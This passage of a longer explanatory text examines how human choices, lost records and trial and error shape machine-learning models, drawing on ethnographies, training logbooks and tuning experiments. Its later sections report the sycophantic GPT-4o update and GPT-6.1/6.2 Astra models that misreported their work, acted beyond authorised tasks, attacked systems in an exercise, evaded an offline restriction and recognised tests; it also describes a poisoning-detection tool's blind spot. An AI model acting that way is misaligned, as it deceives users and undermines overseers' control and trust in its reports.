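Max's next model was for a business that found car loans for people with poor credit. The business sold applicants' details to lenders and dealers, and it wanted to predict which applicants would get a loan. Credit scores would have helped, but it had them for only about 100,000 of a million applicants, and only as ranges. The ranges also varied by supplier, so one might put a score of 490 in 476–525 and another in 451–500.

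The business's staff believed that applicants with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan, so the task became predicting whether an applicant would score above 500. But many applicants scored between 476 and 525 and could have been on either side. Max tried several ways to deal with this, but each made the model worse. He finally deleted everyone in that range from the data. Of the applicants his model then placed above 500, 76 per cent belonged there.

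Max admitted that the solution was imperfect. The 76 per cent score applies to a set of applicants that excludes the most doubtful cases, and no one could tell from the score or the weights that those cases had been removed. An engineer who later took over and trained the network on all the applicants might well see the score fall and conclude that neural networks are unpredictable.

Earlier, Max had noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He took this for an error and planned to correct it, but two senior colleagues stopped him, pointing out that people on good salaries also run up debts and go bankrupt. If he hadn't mentioned his plan in a meeting, his assumption would have gone into the model, perhaps without anyone ever knowing.

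The business staff disliked the result and refused even a pilot test. They said they had received numbers and formulas but no account of how the model reached its decisions. Max, who had used a neural network, could not give one, and he thought it unimportant, since people use many tools they don't understand. The head of data science said he could describe the algorithm in general terms but could not say why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. This ignorance was different from not knowing the reason for the deletion, because a note in a file would have preserved that reason, while even complete records would not have explained the scores.

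People also choose what a model is supposed to achieve. *The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) reports on nearly two years of fieldwork at an applied research laboratory in New York, two training courses for data scientists, and conferences. In spring 2018, the laboratory's staff met to choose a product that would show off multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks together. A senior researcher named Markus remarked that "your objective function is subjective". An objective function is the formula that expresses the goal of training, such as the loss. Markus meant that the team could make it whatever they liked, and here they were looking for a goal that would suit the technique.

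The choice of loss can have large effects even on a small dataset. Suppose the delivery firm has five similar deliveries, which took 20, 20, 20, 20 and 70 minutes, and the model must give one prediction for all of them. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 30 minutes, where the squared errors add up to 2,000 (at 20 minutes they add up to 2,500). If the loss is the size of the error without squaring, the best prediction is 20 minutes, where the errors add up to 50 (at 30 minutes they add up to 80). A dispatcher might reasonably wonder why the model predicts 30 minutes, which none of the deliveries took, when the reason is that somebody chose to square the errors.

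Moss draws the much broader conclusion that researchers turn their own partial view of a problem into apparently objective knowledge, and so strengthen the courts, banks and hospitals that already hold power. The meeting is good evidence that a senior practitioner knew the goal was a choice, but on its own it can't show who gains from the finished systems.

Interviews suggest that teams seldom keep track of such choices. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners about the assumptions in their work. They found that people formed assumptions separately, often dealt with them only after something went wrong, and recorded them vaguely if at all. Max's belief about salaries was one such assumption, and it came to light only because he happened to find it surprising.

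### Work that somebody else began

The person puzzled by a model often did not make the choices behind it. In *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering*, Wolf and Paine (2020) studied four projects at a large technology company they call TechCorp. Two projects lasted about a year or more and two only a few months. Starting in autumn 2017, the researchers interviewed staff, watched them work and helped design some of their tools. They start from earlier research reporting that a team cannot know a model's accuracy before building it. Their own observations mostly concern a more basic problem, the need for developers to find out what they are working with.

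Xavier, a developer who had just joined a team, kept getting errors when he tried to run a teammate's code on his own computer. Both men used Keras, a popular library of ready-made code for neural networks, so neither could see what was wrong, and online forums didn't help. After several days, Xavier complained aloud in the shared office. A colleague asked which version of Keras he had, because the latest release had caused a lot of trouble when people moved code between machines. The Keras version turned out to be the cause of Xavier's errors.

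Somebody in the room already had the information but had no reason to think Xavier needed it. Version conflicts are also a common nuisance in ordinary programming, and Wolf and Paine say that much of what they saw resembles the findings of older research on software teams. Xavier was lucky that his program would not run, because a change of version can also leave a program running and alter its results. This happened when new rounding ruined Boris's training run, a failure that Rahimi presented to a conference as a puzzle.

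Other developers at TechCorp had inherited whole systems. One said that his team had to decide what to keep from previous teams' work. Another had to "dig around" to learn what he could do with a pre-trained model, which is a model that somebody else has trained and that a team adapts or builds on. Developers who use such a model may not know what data it was trained on, and without knowing that, they cannot tell whether they caused a strange output or it came with the model.

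The developers knew what information they were missing. Some tried a tool for detecting "poison", examples that an attacker has planted in the training data. The tool took the numbers from a network's last hidden layer and sorted the examples into two groups by similarity. If one group was much smaller than the other, it probably held the planted examples. Angie, one of the developers, wondered why the inventors had used only the last layer. Laverne saw a possible weakness. In a set of 1,000 pictures with 100 planted ones, the groups might be 900 and 100, but with 500 planted ones they would be equal and the tool would flag nothing. Georgia wanted the inventors to state the conditions in which they had tested the method. These questions are about human choices, and the inventors could have answered most of them in a page.

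When several people build parts of one system, they can also lose track of where a mistake began. People on one TechCorp project were building a tool to trace such errors. A system that classifies legal clauses, for example, may use one model to split the contract into clauses and a second to classify them. If the first model splits a sentence in the wrong place, the second will classify nonsense, and its developer will see what looks like a classification error. The fault may also lie in the data, if someone mislabeled a clause.

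Staff turnover makes this worse, although none of these researchers measured by how much. Both data scientists on DeepNetwork's cancellation project had worked at the company for less than two years. The project manager left in late 2017, at about the time Passi did, and the company lost whatever they knew but had not written down.

### Four years among computer vision researchers

*Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) is the most recent of these ethnographies and deals most directly with opacity. Engdahl followed researchers in computer vision, the field that gets computers to interpret images, for four years. Engdahl conducted 36 interviews, spent a month in a leading academic laboratory in North America, traced the making of a large dataset for 14 months and studied three groups that were adapting existing models. Most of what follows relies on the account of the laboratory, which is an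 unpublished manuscript within the dissertation.

The laboratory's researchers built models largely by joining existing parts, which Engdahl calls "pipeline welding". One project predicted how dancing couples would move. The pipeline first gathered dance videos from the internet, then estimated the dancers' positions in three dimensions from the flat images, using what is known about how joints move. A neural network broke the movements into small pieces from a fixed, numbered set, and a transformer learned to predict the next number, as a chatbot predicts the next word. The researchers then turned the numbers back into moving figures and looked at them.

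If a figure's arm bends the wrong way, the fault could be in the videos, the estimated positions, the stock of pieces or the transformer. Testing each of these alone is manageable. But if the stages affect one another, the number of combinations to test multiplies, as it does with hyperparameters, and each change to an early stage means retraining the later ones.

In another project, the researchers understood both what was wrong and why their fix worked. The project let a user type "find the red chair" and see the chair light up in a three-dimensional scene. It combined a network that reconstructs scenes from photographs with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP tended to describe a whole picture instead of the objects in it, so its output for a coffee cup changed when the view widened to include the table. The team fixed this with what they called a "brute force" solution,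 an older technique that processes a picture at several scales at once.

In other cases they had to work out together what a model was doing. They watched graphs of the loss during training, removed parts of a model to see what changed, and brought odd pictures to meetings. In one reconstruction of a moving scene, a researcher noticed that one building had become two, and the group discussed whether the data or the model's architecture was the cause. Engdahl calls these situations "awareness contexts". The term comes from sociologists who studied dying patients in the 1960s and asked who on a hospital ward knew how ill a patient was. Knowledge of a model is also spread unevenly in a laboratory, and one group may understand a component that baffles another.

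At a laboratory meeting, the group watched an animation, made with a generative model, of a body moving along an S-shaped path. A scientist asked whether the S had been in the training data or whether the model had learned to produce it. The researcher replied, "It's actually something I wrote myself", and added that they had not checked whether the shape was in the training data.

Both of the scientist's explanations attributed the S to the model, but it came from a human choice that only one person in the room knew about. One question cleared this up. If nobody had thought to ask it, or if that person had missed the meeting or moved to another job, the group might have spent days investigating an ability the model didn't have.

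Even when everyone shares what they know, some things remain unexplained. One researcher told Engdahl that experiments help you understand the behaviour of the black box, "but not necessarily why it works". In most of the laboratory's tests, the researchers wanted only to learn enough to fix a fault or choose the next experiment, and then they moved on.

### Tricks, hacks and deadlines

People in the laboratory called some solutions "tricks" and others "hacks". A trick was a clever step that made something work, and a hack was a crude fix that might not last. The same solution could be called either. One researcher explained that you call an idea a hack to talk it down and a trick to be neutral.

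Many tricks never reach the main text of a paper. In the notes accompanying some published code, a researcher found one such trick, which was to lower the learning rate when training a certain kind of model on a large scene. Another was to save copies of the weights at intervals, so that the team could go back to the last good copy if training became unstable. A researcher described learning these tricks as "trying to download everyone else's tricks into your brain". This is the oral tradition that Sutskever spoke of. One scientist Engdahl interviewed thought that the people who write the papers leave the tricks out because they find them too obvious to mention.

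Lack of time also limits what a team learns. Researchers reconstructing body movements from several cameras could not get the proportions of people and objects right. In one meeting, they considered a new tool that was supposed to estimate depth quickly. Some wanted to explore it, but others thought it too untested, so the group chose methods it trusted to give results in the time available and put off finding out what the new tool could do. Researchers also worried about looking old-fashioned, because a reliable but familiar method could be called a "hack". Someone who later asks why a published model has a particular design may get only a technical reason, even if the team also rejected an alternative because it had too little time to try it or thought it out of fashion.

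At another meeting, researchers complained about the pressure to keep beating the best benchmark scores. Some argued for slower work and more intellectual risk. They said benchmarks drove progress but also narrowed what counted as valuable. Their complaint fits the argument by Sculley, Rahimi and their colleagues that the field rewards wins over knowledge.

### Answers from outside the network

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-year study of developers building a system to help a large international organisation hire staff. The developers at first wanted to keep recruitment experts "out the loop" and let the algorithm find the truth in the data. Working on the system made both sides reflect on how they knew what they knew, and the developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and letting it in. They ended up combining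 machine learning with expert judgement.

Engdahl watched something similar happen in a single meeting. A biologist called John was filming seabirds on a ledge and using a model to track each one by the ring on its foot. When the birds crowded together, the software gave one bird's number to another. Computer vision specialists proposed other text-reading software, a network trained only on hard cases, and a technique for tracking human joints. None of this seemed to help. Then John mentioned that the birds' feet heat up after fishing, and that an infrared camera could detect this. Someone realised that a bird pushing into the group would have hot feet, which would distinguish it from its neighbours. The group agreed to try heat sensors at one station because they were too expensive to use with all 40 cameras.

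The team needed a fact about birds rather than a better understanding of the network's weights, and John didn't think to mention that fact until the meeting had gone on for some time. A team without a biologist might have kept changing hyperparameters and blamed the model.

The same point applies to data. In the project Engdahl followed for 14 months, a large company and several universities built a dataset of videos recorded by people wearing head-mounted cameras as they cooked, sewed or repaired things. Its creators described the activities as unscripted and captured "in the wild". Engdahl interviewed the people who wore the cameras and found that the creators had advised them how to record and agreed with them what each activity should include. A model could do well on these videos but worse on footage from somebody who had received no advice. A developer who trusted the label "in the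 wild" would find the difference hard to explain.

### How much do teams need to know?

Engdahl thinks people exaggerate the strangeness of machine learning. Programmers could in principle follow older kinds of programs from start to finish, and computer scientists came to expect such clarity. Engdahl argues that this clarity was the exception, since chemists and sociologists have long studied things they could see only in part. On this view, deep learning has returned computer science to the normal condition of a science.

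Engdahl's account is persuasive about the daily work, in which researchers probe, compare and argue much as people do in other laboratories, but it passes over how much access they have to what they study. The builders of a network can read every weight and rerun every step, while a chemist has no complete description of every molecule in the flask. Yet the builders still face the learning opacity that Stein and Raidl describe. Scientists in other fields usually expect better access to improve their understanding, so this ignorance is less ordinary than Engdahl suggests.

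Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 practitioners at start-ups and other organisations with fewer resources than the largest companies for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021). The interviewees found that probing a model and keeping careful records gave them an adequate understanding of it. This counts against any claim that builders in general feel helpless. It also fits the episodes above, in which a record of the deleted applicants or the hand-written S would have removed the mystery with almost no effort. But how much understanding is adequate depends on the job. An engineer can test whether a model works on wet days, while someone who has to justify a refused loan needs a reason for that one decision.

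Nick Seaver, the anthropologist who described the engineer adjusting a music-recommendation system by ear, goes further and argues that an observer who looks widely enough can find human decisions behind any algorithmic one. The fieldwork supports him surprisingly well. People chose the 500 threshold, the squared error and the S-shaped path. Each choice explains something that would otherwise seem to come from the machine itself, so anyone who calls the result magic has stopped looking for human decisions too soon.

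His argument explains less about how a choice leads to its result, as Shazeer's appeal to divine benevolence illustrates. Listing the decisions shows who is responsible for a model and where to look for errors, but it doesn't remove learning opacity.

Belief in what algorithms can do may also have a social use. *Algorithms as Fetish* (Thomas, Nafus and Sherman, 2018) draws on 43 interviews with computer vision professionals and compares algorithms to fetishes, objects to which people give power. It treats this faith as a kind of social agreement rather than a mistake. Investors, managers and engineers have to commit money and time before anyone knows whether a system will work, and a shared belief in the algorithm lets them do so. This helps explain why the analyst at DeepNetwork expected 80 or 90 per cent from a model nobody had yet built. Some developers try to lower such hopes. One at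 TechCorp told Wolf and Paine that clients need to hear that "there is no magic in the model".

### Who let the researchers in

All of this fieldwork depended on permission. DeepNetwork hired Passi for his technical skills, had its lawyers vet the project and decided which material he could collect, although he and Jackson alone analysed it. Working as a data scientist helped him follow technical conversations that an outsider would have missed, but it also made business staff hesitate to criticise the data scientists in front of him. The data scientists, in turn, were surprised when he asked them to explain things he obviously knew. An observer who shares a team's habits may also overlook its unspoken assumptions because he makes them himself.

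The samples are small, and the researchers picked episodes because they were revealing. Nobody knows how many strange results turn out to have a simple human cause, like the S, and how many remain unexplained. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), by Nahar and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. It combines 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners, and groups over 500 mentions of difficulties. The troubles at DeepNetwork and TechCorp were therefore probably not peculiar to those two companies. But the counts don't show how common each difficulty is, because difficulties that more researchers asked about will be mentioned more often.

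The corporate fieldwork is also getting old. Passi left DeepNetwork in 2017, and the last of the four projects at TechCorp ended in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Engdahl's fieldwork is more recent, from 2021 to 2025, but it was mainly in universities, where groups share computers, in one case by timetable, and have little capacity for large experiments. None of these ethnographers worked among the people who train the largest language models. The companies that train those models can do far more test runs than a university group, which should reduce process opacity, but they also divide the work among many more people, which should increase it.

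## Records of trial and error in real projects

An ethnographer can follow only a handful of teams, but software that logs training runs can cover hundreds of builders, including many who would never let an observer into a meeting. The logs contain settings and scores and very little about motives, but they show how people search and how often the search succeeds. To judge that success rate, it helps to know how well someone would do by searching with no knowledge at all.

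### Why blind trial works

In random search, a program draws each configuration by chance from a range that a person has chosen, trains a model with it, and keeps the best. Suppose a fraction q of the configurations in the range is good. One draw misses with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If "good" means the best 5 per cent, the probability that at least one of 60 random draws is good is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. *Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018), a paper on forecasting traffic, applies the formula to 50 draws and gets more than 90 per cent.

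The total number of configurations doesn't appear in the formula. For the network with 15 hyperparameters and 30.5 billion configurations, sixty one-minute runs take an hour and will probably include at least one of the best 1.5 billion. This largely explains how people can build a working model without being able to say why it works.

The same sixty draws leave the team with a good configuration but almost no idea what lies around it. Splitting each of the 15 ranges in half gives 32,768 regions, and sixty draws leave at least 32,708 of them unsampled. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that an unlucky search can neglect entire regions. Even with three hyperparameters and eight regions, eight random draws will reach all eight only about once in 400 attempts.

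*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) points out that random search's guarantee needs no assumptions about how the settings affect the result, whereas more sophisticated methods often need the loss to change smoothly. The drawback is that random search cannot take advantage of an easy problem. If the loss falls steadily as the learning rate rises, a person will notice after a few runs, but random search will keep drawing low values as often as before.

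The formula covers only rank, and the top 5 per cent of a bad range is still bad. For the same 95 per cent chance, reaching the top 1 per cent takes 299 draws, and the top 0.1 per cent about 3,000. A guarantee that holds whenever the searcher stops has to be weaker. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) derives one that, for 60 draws, reaches only about the top 20 per cent.

How well random selection works depends on the range of configurations it draws from. *A Meta-Level Learning Algorithm for Sequential Hyper-Parameter Space Reduction in AutoML* (2023) tries to explain why an automated system did well even after a program discarded many of its configurations at random. Experts had already chosen those configurations to suit a wide variety of problems. In the paper's example, 50 of 10,000 configurations are close to the best, and the program keeps 1,000 at random. The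 chance that at least one good configuration survives is 99.3 per cent. It would be 91.8 per cent with 25 good configurations and 10 per cent with only one.

More sophisticated programs add further human choices. *Making a Science of Model Search* (2012) tested a method that compares the settings of the best runs so far with those of the rest, then tries values that are more common among the best. The method has settings of its own, such as how many runs count as "best". Its developers chose these by hand, by looking at the curves, and admitted in the paper that this was "something of a departure from the spirit of this research".

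The formula also assumes that the team can recognise a winner, although chance affects the score of every run. Above all, it assumes that the team can afford n runs. If one run costs 5 million dollars and takes a month, sixty runs cost 300 million and take five years in sequence. A team that can pay for only one run, with settings chosen at random, has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top 5 per cent. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that random search gives as many resources to configurations that start badly as to the others, and describes methods that stop the poor ones early. Those methods save money if early results reliably predict later ones, but in cases of grokking they do not. Builders of large language models therefore test settings on small models first, then fix problems in the big run as they arise.

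### Half a million runs on OpenML

OpenML is a website where people share datasets and log their attempts, or "runs", at building models for them. In *Demystifying a Dark Art*, Lee, Xin and colleagues (2020) analysed 475,297 runs by 295 users, leaving out bots and the site's own developers. All the runs used scikit-learn, a library of mostly older methods such as decision trees. The study therefore has little to do with deep networks, but it shows trial and error with technology that is comparatively easy to understand.

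The researchers grouped the runs into 2,557 sequences, each containing one user's attempts at one task. They inferred how the user had worked from the gaps between runs. Long, uneven gaps suggest somebody reading a result and deciding what to change, while short, even gaps suggest a program looping through a list. They classed 2,181 sequences as manual, 208 as automated and 168 as mixed. The manual sequences contained, on average, less than 0.2 per cent as many runs as the automated ones, so loops produced most of the runs and people working by hand produced at most about 2 per cent.

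Lee and colleagues counted every run after a sequence's best one as wasted. Manual users wasted 31 per cent of their runs, or about one run each, while automated sequences wasted 47 per cent, or about 1,026. The researchers attribute the difference to what each group changed. In manual sequences, 45 per cent of the runs switched to a different type of model, whereas 93 per cent of automated runs adjusted a model's hyperparameters, often those of a model that was never going to do well.

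That explanation is plausible, but chance alone could produce similar percentages. If somebody picks configurations at random, the best one is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence. On average, a third of a three-run sequence comes after the best run, and about half of a thousand-run sequence does. These figures are close to the 31 and 47 per cent that the study found. Most of the difference in waste could come from people giving up sooner.

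Automated search still reached better results. For the same task, the best AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 3 per cent higher in automated and mixed sequences than in manual ones. Lee and colleagues think this was because automated search explored more options. It tried an average of 3.2 ways of preparing the data, against 1.5 by hand. The random-search formula also suggests this result, because the best of a thousand draws tends to beat the best of three.

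They nevertheless call the gap "negligible". That word better describes another of their comparisons, in which scores rose from the first run to the best by 6.6 per cent in manual sequences and 7.1 per cent in automated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. If both groups improved equally and the automated group finished higher, it probably started higher too. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the people who write loops rather than from the loops.

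Single cases give better evidence of skill than these averages. In the task that attracted the most users, a model had to decide from a recording whether a speaker had an American accent. Of the 3,686 recordings, 98.35 per cent were American, which left only about 61 examples of other accents. The most successful user added oversampling, a technique that creates artificial examples of the rare group, and the score rose sharply. The user then made a controlled comparison with one extra run, going back to an earlier type of model. The score dropped, and the user returned to the better model in the next run.

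Two other users worked on the same task, one for 168 runs and the other for more than a hundred. Both mostly adjusted hyperparameters and never tried oversampling. The range they searched contained hardly any good configurations, so q, the chance that a run would find one, was near zero, and extra runs were almost useless.

Some of the missing knowledge was already in print. Guidelines recommend the k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts from the most similar past examples, for small and medium datasets. About 61 per cent of the users who worked on the largest datasets chose it anyway, and it scored worst of the three most common methods. This advice fits Domingos's remark that much of the black art is easy to communicate, but it helps only users who read it.

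The logs don't show why users did what they did. Lee and colleagues assume that the best user went back to the earlier model to test an idea, but the logs would look the same if the user had done it on a whim. A diary would be needed to learn the reasons as well as the results. Lee and colleagues also warn that OpenML's users, who include students, may not be typical.

### The logbook of OPT-175B

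In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that it had built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. It also published the engineers' logbook, which shows what went wrong during training.

Most of the interruptions had ordinary causes. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) describes a training run that used 992 graphics processors at once. Over two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimate that the software restarted it automatically at least 70 more times. They replaced over 100 machines during a run that needed only 124 at a time, with eight processors in each.

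The other problem was divergence, in which the loss suddenly climbs and doesn't come back down. The engineers' response involved the way OPT saved memory in training. It used 16-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic, and in that format a gradient of 0.00000001 rounds to zero. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a large factor, which enlarges all the gradients, and then divides them by the same factor before the update. If an enlarged gradient exceeds the format's maximum of 65,504, the software skips the update and reduces the factor.

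The engineers noticed that three things tended to happen together. The loss diverged, this factor collapsed towards zero, and the numbers coming out of the last layer grew very large. They used the pattern to choose where to restart. They went back to saved weights from a time when the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's numbers would shrink. They also changed settings while the run was under way:

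| Change during the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Restart from earlier weights with a lower learning rate | Training recovered |
| Cap the overall size of the gradient at 0.3 instead of 1.0 | Training became steadier early on |
| Replace AdamW, a version of Adam, with plain gradient descent | Progress soon stalled, and the team changed back |
| Reset the scaling factor | Some divergences ended and others did not |
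| Install a newer version of Megatron, a library for training large models | The numbers inside the network stayed smaller and training sped up |

A lower learning rate could be expected to help because large steps overshoot, but that doesn't explain why this run behaved well one day and diverged the next. The engineers could treat the symptoms but did not identify the cause. They understood why replacing a broken machine helped, whereas they reset the factor because doing so worked often enough to be worth trying.

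Google had a similar experience with PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, and investigated the cause further. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) describes about 20 sudden spikes in the loss. Each time, the team restarted training from roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. To test whether bad data was the cause, they trained on the same batches from a different set of saved weights, and no spike appeared. So the spikes required a combination of particular data and particular weights. Google kept skipping batches even though the experiment had ruled out bad data alone as the cause.

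### SmolLM3 starts again

In October 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, published a much more readable account, the *Smol Training Playbook*. It describes how a team trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 384 processors for about a month. Before the main run, the team tested its design choices in smaller runs, changing one thing at a time.

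The run slowed down within hours of starting. The 24 terabytes of training data were on shared storage, which was dropping parts of the data and fetching them again. The team copied the data onto each machine's own disks. Some slowdowns remained, and the engineers found that they got worse with the number of steps planned for the run, because the program that supplied the data was building an index that grew with that number. They switched to a different program, and the loss became noisier. The new program was putting neighbouring passages of the same document into one batch, so a poor document could spoil a whole batch. They shuffled the data beforehand, and the noise went away.

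The last fault was the most expensive. After a trillion tokens of training, the loss was falling normally, but the model was doing worse on tests of actual tasks than its predecessor SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights. The small trial runs had ruled out most of the changes between the two models. One remaining possible cause was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer between processors, in this case two. The team trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The code had been giving both processors the same random seed, so both parts of a layer started with matching random weights when they should have been different. The fix was tiny, but the team had to discard the training and start again.

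All four faults had causes you could state in a sentence, and all were in the software and storage around the network. The last one could easily have been misread. The model was learning and its loss curve looked healthy, so a team with no predecessor to compare it with might have concluded that the architecture was disappointing and passed that belief on to others.

Hugging Face also had enough computing power to learn by trial and error. Its trial runs, debugging and restart took 161,280 processor-hours, about 58% as many as the 276,480 used for the main run.

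### An update that flattered its users

Language models also turn out differently than their developers intended even when nothing visibly fails in training. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

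*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) reviews the decisions behind a chatbot update. After its initial training, a chatbot goes through reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores its answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

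An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. A user presents a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on expected thumbs-up feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the feedback counts for 40 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.68. The model's behaviour reverses after only a moderate change in weighting, with both rewards still in use.

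Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the trial over the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a model highly for flattering them.

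The testers' unease is some evidence that experienced people can notice a problem before they can define it. But we can't tell from one case how often such feelings are right, and OpenAI has no reason to publish cases where testers had doubts and the release went well.

OpenAI's explanation was also tentative. The update combined several changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially thought that together they might have caused the problem. To find out, it would have had to train versions with different combinations of the changes. It solved the problem for users by restoring the old model, which didn't require knowing the cause.

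### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI caught a later problem before release. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

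The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to succeed on this point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it strays beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol strayed 48 per cent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent.

A score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that oversteps in 2 per cent of cases still has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98^100) of getting through 100 trials without a lapse. The calculation is the same as for random search, with a bad action as the target. The result also depends on the situation being tested. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised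 attacks on software suppliers in a simulation.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, partly explained GPT-6.1's behaviour. The company had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour. This is plausible, because a model that keeps trying after the permitted routes fail may try unauthorised ones. But the explanation doesn't show which part of the training produced the trade-off. Hugging Face did trace its result to a specific part of training, by training one model with the split and one without.

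According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to give the same underlying model more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model and a smaller companion did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Inaccurate reporting, one of the faults that had held up GPT-6.1, was therefore still worse in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

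The same blogger complains of a lack of curiosity about the tests on which scores fell, since OpenAI should presumably have some idea why. The DeepNetwork team had the opposite habit of investigating its bad numbers but not its good ones.

OpenAI also stopped training that year because its models had acted without authorisation, a reason that doesn't appear in Meta's logbook. During a security exercise in the summer, hundreds of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *path to astra* says that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and restarted one large run only on 28 August. On 20 September another model, which was supposed to be working offline, got round the restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours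 later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training of the most capable systems resumed only after the company had cut off the models' internet access. The effect of that fix is easy to understand, and it works even if nobody knows why the model got round the restriction.

### Failures nobody published

Irpan's complaint about unpublished failures also applies to diaries, since most of them come from runs that ended in a usable model. Suppose 100 teams lower the learning rate after their runs diverge, and this rescues 60 of the runs. If the other 40 teams give up and publish nothing, readers will find 60 diaries, all reporting that the change worked. Engineers will then treat a moderately successful remedy as a rule, and the next one whose run it fails to save will think something uncanny has happened.

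When a record was written also affects what it contains. Meta's engineers wrote their logbook during the run, before they knew which ideas were mistaken, and it leaves many questions unresolved. Hugging Face wrote its account afterwards, when the team knew the answers, and it reads as if every problem had a known cause. Either record may omit choices that nobody thought worth mentioning, like Max's decision to delete applicants at DeepNetwork.

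The publishers also had something to gain. Meta was presenting itself as more open than OpenAI, and Hugging Face's playbook is a good advertisement for its tools and expertise. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had already noticed the flattery, when staying silent would have done it more harm. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it could show restraint while its chief executive was publicly calling for a slower pace, although giving up a planned release did hurt the company and help a rival. These motives don't make the accounts false, but they make a company more likely to publish a fault it has found and fixed than one it still can't explain.

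## Experiments on practitioners' skill and foresight

To test whether experienced builders have real skill, an experimenter can give everyone the same task and record every result. Diaries and logs are inconclusive because people choose their own projects and mostly publish the ones that went well. In some experiments, participants try to improve a model over a series of runs, seeing the score after each one. In others, they predict a run's result before it starts. Practitioners call both abilities "intuition", but people seem to be much better at improving a model than at predicting results.

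### Thirty-one people and one network

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), Anand, Wang and colleagues had 31 people tune the same network, which sorted photographs into ten classes. Participants had to choose four hyperparameters, including the batch size and the training method, and could change 11 others from their default values. They had at most two hours, during which they watched the loss and could cancel any run that looked hopeless. The researchers kept the names of the dataset and the network secret so that nobody could look up settings that had worked before. They then trained each person's final configuration ten times with different random seeds and measured its accuracy on new images.

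Eight participants had no experience of deep learning, 12 had less than nine months, and 11 had more. The study calls the last group experts, though nine months is a fairly low threshold.

Experience and final accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.60. This measure compares the participants' order by experience with their order by accuracy, and runs from −1 to 1. Among five people, it would be 0.60 if the two orders matched except that the least experienced person and the middle one had swapped places. For 31 people, a rough 95 per cent interval (a range calculated by a method that includes the true value 95 times in 100) runs from 0.3 to 0.8. Experience therefore probably does go with better results, but the link could be anywhere from weak to strong.

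Anand and colleagues also report that the three groups differed significantly on Levene's test, which compares how spread out the scores are within each group. If novices scored 20, 50 and 80 and experts scored 48, 50 and 52, the averages would be identical, but with enough people Levene's test would show a significant difference. The result is still interesting because consistency is part of skill, but the evidence that experienced people got higher scores comes from the rank correlation.

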